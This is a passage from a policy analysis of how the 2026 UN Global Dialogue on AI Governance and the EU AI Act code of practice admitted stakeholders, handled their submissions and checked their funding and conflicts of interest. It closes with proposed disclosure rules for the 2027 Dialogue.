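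The organisers required only UN agency staff to register from their official email addresses. They didn't require this of NGOs or companies, although the check takes almost no effort and would stop a stranger from using the name of an active organisation.

The organisers could have screened participants further, because they reviewed and confirmed every request. The page listed no criteria for the review and no way to contest a refusal, and there seems to be no public count of refusals. The review might have caught a few impostors or kept out an awkward critic, and an outsider couldn't tell which had happened. The UN was more open about its AI Dialogue Partnerships Hub, an online showcase for AI projects, and published eligibility criteria for it.

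The rules on the page also barred anyone without a formal affiliation from attending. This makes the letter workable, since an unaffiliated person has no head of organisation to sign it. But it burdens some people with much to say, such as a freelance researcher or an engineer who has just resigned from an AI company over safety. They could send a written submission as individuals, but to attend they had to find an organisation willing to nominate them.

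The hypothetical Global Alliance of Small AI Developers would have passed the checks AI forums have used so far. Its employee has a letter from the board, and nobody would have asked about the company that pays 80% of the alliance's budget.

### How many came

Officials gave different figures for attendance.

| Who gave the figure | Participants | Stakeholder entities | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
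| A co-chair, on the opening day | More than 4,000 | 1,800 | |
| The EU's diplomatic service | Over 4,200 | | More than 170 |
| Both co-chairs, two days later | 2,200 | | Over 100 |
| The UN, afterwards | Over 3,000 | More than 1,000 | 163 |

The first row comes from the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the second from EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, and the third from the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). The last row, from the United Nations' *FAQ*, gives the official count. The high figures probably include people who registered but never arrived, and the lowest may leave out a category of delegates.

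If the figure of 1,800 organisations counts registrations and about 1,000 attended, then about 800 passed the check but did not attend, perhaps because they could not get visas or afford the air fare.

The FAQ doesn't break down the thousand organisations by sector. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026), a much smaller meeting in Geneva on 8 July had 180 attendees, including 70 from civil society, 19 from governments and 17 from industry. The initiative, which brings together technology companies, human rights groups, academics and investors, helped organise the meeting.

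### What happened to 1,532 submissions

Before the meeting, governments, organisations and individuals could answer a questionnaire. The UN counted 1,532 unique submissions by the deadline of 30 April 2026 and published them on its website. Rivals and journalists can therefore check them, which they cannot do with ECOSOC's application files because those are unpublished.

Submitters chose their own stakeholder category. The OECD's submission (2026) begins with its name, stakeholder category ("International Organisation"), region, website and a contact, but has nothing on funding or members. Readers don't need that information for the OECD, or for the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose name makes its interest plain and whose submission asked for industry to take part "on equal footing with governments" (CCIA, 2026). A reader would learn much less from the same opening details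 about the invented alliance, which could call itself private sector or civil society.

These labels matter because people use them to describe the submissions as a whole. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) found it striking that civil society sent the largest share of submissions and that more than half came from Asia and Africa. The result is encouraging, and 1,532 texts are few enough to read, unlike the millions of comments in the American net neutrality case. But the shares count organisations under labels and regions they chose for themselves, so they don't show how many people supported each text.

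The UN says the submissions informed the agenda and the discussions, but no public document traces an idea from a submission to the programme. The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia to the UN, grouped the resolution's seven themes into four clusters: opportunities, divides between countries, safety, and human rights. The UN attributes this grouping to feedback from member states, and the co-chairs had issued a draft of the themes and structure on 1 April, a month before the deadline for submissions. The UN also says that stakeholders helped to develop the subtopics and guiding questions. Submissions could therefore have shaped the detail of the sessions more than the number of sessions or their subjects.

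### Four places for stakeholders

A government minister and a stakeholder together led each cluster. In a letter that the United Nations (2026) published on 8 June, the co-chairs reported 366 expressions of interest from almost 200 people and organisations for these eight places. They chose the following stakeholders:

- Rashid Khan, co-founder of the AI company Yellow.ai, for opportunities
- Jovan Kurbalija, director of DiploFoundation, which trains diplomats, for divides between countries
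- Rebecca Finlay, chief executive of the Partnership on AI, for safety
- Linda Bonyo, founder of Lawyers Hub Africa, for human rights

Applications closed on 28 May, after an extension, and the co-chairs announced the selection 11 days later. UN staff did the first analysis of the applications. The criteria included expertise, relevance to the theme, the applicant's seniority, and balance of region, gender and perspective. The United Nations had asked stakeholders to apply at the level of "senior representative or equivalent", which favours organisations large enough to have a hierarchy.

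The list is reasonably balanced, with a company, two nonprofits that work across sectors, and an African legal group, but none of the published criteria concerned money or conflicts of interest. Large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, and universities and campaign groups have since joined. The Partnership doesn't hide this history, and its mixed membership may be a good reason to have it lead a discussion on safety. But the letter gave delegates only a name and a title.

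The co-leads opened the sessions, helped to finish the programmes and helped to "capture key insights" from the debate, so they could have some influence over who spoke and what went into the record.

Speaking time was scarce too. Giving each of the 1,000 stakeholder organisations three minutes would have taken 50 hours, and the meeting lasted two days. Stakeholders applied through an online form to speak in sessions with a fixed list of speakers.

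### Who paid for the tickets

The resolution encourages governments, companies and foundations to fund the Dialogue and the attendance of people from developing countries "through voluntary contributions that are made public". The UN's FAQ lists four contributors for 2026: the ASEAN Foundation, the Slovak foreign ministry, and two German political foundations, the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung and the Heinrich Böll Foundation. After a global call, the secretariat selected the people who received support. This is a sensible safeguard because donors have less influence over travellers they can't choose.

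The list doesn't give amounts or show who paid for each participant's travel. In *Global Majority AI Fellowship*, the Heinrich Böll Foundation also announced its own scheme for civil society experts from the Global South. It covered flights, local transport and up to three nights in Geneva, according to CADE's *Heinrich Böll Foundation launches fellowship for Global South voices in AI governance*. The foundation sponsored these experts openly, and many would not have attended without its support.

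The rule doesn't cover a company that sends ten of its own staff or pays a trade association's delegates, because these payments aren't contributions to the Dialogue. The public therefore can't learn who pays for the best-funded participants, though it can learn the most about funding for those with the least money. The climate talks do better because all observers are asked who is paying for them, though they may decline to answer.

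### What civil society asked for, and what it thought afterwards

Campaign groups had told the co-chairs early what they wanted. In March, four people from the Global Network Initiative and a university centre in Delhi set out requests in Hickock (2026), in *Oral Input into the Informal Stakeholder Consultation on the Global Dialogue*. They wanted a timetable of consultations, a public collection of submissions, and summaries explaining how outside input had affected decisions. In April, 32 organisations signed the letter in Derechos Digitales' *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Among other things, they asked for:

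- a civil society liaison to help the co-chairs, including with their summary
- at least half of the speaking time for non-governmental participants
- background papers at least seven working days in advance
- reports showing where participants agreed and disagreed, and what became of their input
- measures against reprisals for taking part

The UN met some of these requests by publishing the submissions and holding consultations online and in several regions. It doesn't seem to have appointed a liaison, unless the stakeholder co-leads count as one.

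Neither document asked the UN to find out who funds or directs the participants. Groups that have seen ECOSOC's committee use questions about money against critics have good reason not to invite more such questions, and many of the signatories are in more immediate danger from reprisals than from front groups. The omission meant that the organisers faced organised pressure to admit more people but hardly any to learn who they were.

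The assessments afterwards were polite about the co-chairs but critical of the format. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions found that women and Indigenous Peoples were among the underrepresented groups, and that governments and other participants had few chances to engage directly. The coalitions asked for help with visas and a clearer explanation of the cluster leaders' role. They also asked organisers to confirm speakers explicitly and to stop changing panel formats less than two weeks ahead, which suggests that both had been problems in July.

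At the meeting on 8 July, participants asked for clearer selection criteria and complained that they couldn't see how their input shaped outcomes. Global Partners Digital, a London group that helps civil society follow such processes, rates the forum "partly open" in its *UN AI Governance*.

Aneja and Gupta make a more basic criticism. They argue that opening another channel for talk achieves little when campaigners and researchers documented most of the harms years ago and the UN has no power to make anyone act. They want formal ways for evidence from affected communities to shape the findings. They also regret that the United States took little or no part in the Dialogue and that military uses of AI were largely missing. The resolution limits the Dialogue to non-military AI, so governments had settled that part of the agenda before any stakeholder could register.

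Influence is hard to judge from outside. For example, the five coalitions asked the co-chairs to endorse a precautionary approach to AI and clear prohibitions ("red lines") on the most dangerous uses. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas of emerging agreement in the co-chairs' summary: weighing AI's promise against its risks, narrowing the divides between countries, protecting human rights and especially children, and cooperating internationally. Neither request is among them. The co-chairs may have found too little support in the room, or they may have thought governments would object. Outsiders can't tell why the requests were left out without the kind of report that the 32 groups had requested.

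### What the scientists must declare

Resolution 79/325 sets much stricter rules for the 40 experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which it created, than for other participants. The panel assesses the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects each year and presents its report at the Dialogue. The Secretary-General recommends the experts after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. They serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than two may come from the same country or the same employer.

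Candidates must make "full disclosure of all conflicts of interest", including financial, professional and personal ones that may affect their impartiality. They submit the declaration with their nomination, and members must keep it up to date.

Governments strengthened this rule during negotiations. A June 2025 draft from the United Nations (2025) only encouraged candidates to declare interests, and the next version required them to, as Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* noted. However, the final text omits the June draft's reference to "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. A professor whose laboratory hopes for a grant from an AI company might reasonably think that this is not yet a conflict.

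The resolution doesn't specify who examines the declarations, whether the public can read them, or when a member must step back from a chapter. As with ICANN's statements of interest, a carefully written false declaration could go undetected unless outsiders can compare it with a company's list of grants, so publishing the declarations would be the most useful addition.

Oddly, an expert who writes a paragraph of the panel's report must disclose a consultancy, but a stakeholder co-lead who helps record the conclusions of a whole session does not have to.

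### What is settled for New York

The second Dialogue takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, back-to-back with a UN forum on science and technology, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea as its co-chairs. The UN has yet to publish the rules for registration, so there is still time to change them. Visas will be a further check, and American officials rather than the UN decide who gets them.

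The resolution requires the new co-chairs, unlike their predecessors, to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings" about the priorities for governing AI internationally. The results will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that called for the Dialogue. During that review, the General Assembly may also decide whether the Dialogue and the panel continue. Only governments will agree on the common understandings, but the co-chairs are to take account of the earlier summary and stakeholders' contributions.

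The panel's influence may also grow. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) urges the co-chairs to use the panel's work as a "trusted scientific compass" for the consultations. If they do, the panel members' declarations will matter more than they did in Geneva.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts legal duties on companies that develop general-purpose models, and stricter ones on developers of the most capable models. The Act also provides for a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet these duties. Until formal technical standards exist, developers that sign the code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, while those that don't sign have to show by other means that they meet the same duties. The code's wording can therefore affect what companies outside the EU, including those in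 California, have to test.

The EU AI Act gives model developers a different role from other participants. Article 56 lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, invite all developers of those models to "participate" in drawing up the code of practice. Civil society organisations, other companies, academics and independent experts "may support the process".

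The AI Office's call for participants ran from 30 July to 25 August 2024. Those eligible included model developers, companies that build products on the models, other industry bodies, civil society groups, organisations of copyright holders, academics and independent experts. Unlike the UN, the office admitted individuals for their expertise. It checked applicants' eligibility. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the online opening plenary on 30 September.

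The participants worked in four groups, covering transparency and copyright, assessment of the most serious risks, technical measures against those risks, and companies' internal governance. Thirteen experts chaired the groups and wrote the drafts. The AI Office required the chairs to have no financial or other interests that could compromise their independence. Participants commented in writing on successive drafts, and the final code appeared on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the date set in the Act.

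In addition to giving developers places in the plenary, the AI Office invited them to separate workshops with the chairs in each drafting round. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor corporate lobbying, alleged that these workshops gave the largest technology companies privileged access and had helped them weaken the text. They said other participants had little chance to speak and submitted questions mainly through an online tool, where people voted on which ones they wanted answered.

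The Commission's answer is based on how it designed the process. It had announced the workshops at the start and promised to share minutes with the whole plenary. Independent chairs wrote the drafts, and everybody could comment on them. When it published the code, the Commission stressed that more than 1,000 stakeholders had contributed.

Extra meetings with developers are easy to defend on some subjects. Only a company that has trained a large model knows how long a particular safety test takes or what breaks when it fails, and the chairs would have written a worse text without asking. The meetings are harder to defend on copyright, where developers and copyright holders have opposing interests and both know relevant facts. A coalition of copyright holders complained in July 2025 that the drafters had largely ignored its detailed comments. Minutes let people who weren't at a meeting learn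 what was said, but not respond during it.

It is uncertain whether the access changed the text. Human rights groups objected that later drafts made it optional for developers to assess some risks, such as large-scale discrimination. That change fits the charge, but the chairs may have made it on the merits, and written comments and ordinary political lobbying pushed in the same direction. The access didn't satisfy every company, since Meta refused to sign and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

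Separate channels also make it more important to know who is behind each participant. Suppose the company that funds the invented alliance develops large models. It could have attended the workshops under its own name while the alliance commented in a working group as the voice of small firms. If the alliance had agreed with the developers, the chairs might well have concluded that large and small companies wanted the same thing.

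### Fair access, sound process, good results

Political scientists who study the EU, notably Fritz Scharpf and Vivien Schmidt, distinguish three kinds of legitimacy. Input legitimacy means that the people affected have a fair chance to be heard, throughput legitimacy means that those in charge handle what they hear openly and without favour, and output legitimacy means that the outcome solves the problem. Jongen and Scholte's surveys of ICANN measured people's confidence in an institution, which is different from all three.

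| Sense | UN Global Dialogue | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Fair access | Wide: 163 countries, and companies and NGOs alike, but no unaffiliated people in the hall | Wide for those with an interest or expertise, but developers had an extra channel |
| Sound process | Public submissions, but no public explanation of how the organisers used them or reviewed registrations | Independent chairs, successive drafts and minutes, but unequal chances to speak |
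| Good results | Too early to judge, and nobody has to act on the summary | A text that companies can use, and most leading Western developers signed at least part of it |

A hidden sponsor distorts access by giving one interest two voices, and it harms the process because drafters can't weigh a statement properly without knowing whose it is. The results needn't suffer, since a front group can recommend a good rule, as the child safety coalition in California perhaps did. A forum still can't defend weak checks by pointing to a sensible outcome, because the parties who lost would have no reason to accept that it was sensible once they learned who had argued for it.

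The three senses can also conflict. The EU's workshops probably improved the results on technical matters but made access less equal. The UN's letterhead rule kept access wide, but the organisers knew little about whom they were hearing. Under a stricter rule they would have known more, but access would have narrowed, and small groups without a lawyer would have dropped out first.

### Whether a text that nobody negotiates needs fewer checks

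The UN says the Dialogue is "not a negotiating forum". The summary contains the co-chairs' own observations, which Global Partners Digital notes reduces its political weight. One argument against strict checks is that a front group gains little by influencing a text that no government has to obey, so the checks would burden a thousand honest organisations to prevent a small harm.

This argument holds for admission to the meeting, as it does for the IGF's open registration. It is much weaker for the summary, which governments will use after the Geneva meeting. Egriselda López, one of the first co-chairs, told reporters that the summary and the panel's report would serve as a basis for the common understandings that governments are to decide in 2027. Whoever shaped the summary will have shaped the starting point of that negotiation, and by then few of the officials involved will remember who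 said what in July.

A text written without negotiation needs more care in one respect. When governments negotiate wording, delegations can challenge phrases they dislike, and one of them will usually notice a phrase that serves a single company. A summary doesn't go through this process. Two ambassadors listen to hundreds of speakers and decide which views recur. If five groups with the same undisclosed funder made the same point in four different sessions, the ambassadors could record it in good faith as a common theme.

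Participants in the EU's code didn't negotiate the text either. They commented and the independent chairs chose the words, but the code still acquired legal effect. The absence of negotiation is therefore a poor guide to how much checking a forum needs. It is more useful to ask what will happen to the text next and who, besides the drafters, could spot a planted phrase.

By that standard, the Dialogue could keep its light entry check and add a few others before it meets in New York. The four stakeholder co-leads could fill in the declaration that the 40 panel members already make. Speakers and panellists could file a short statement of interest, which would also suit the IGF, with the same confidential route for people at risk. The submission form could include questions on who provides most of the organisation's money and how its members agreed to the text.

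The common understandings deserve the most attention, although no stakeholder will vote on them. If the new co-chairs quote an outside contribution in their drafts, they could name its author and main funder beside it. Governments would then know whose idea they were being asked to adopt. With the hypothetical alliance's proposal, they would see the name of the company that pays for it.
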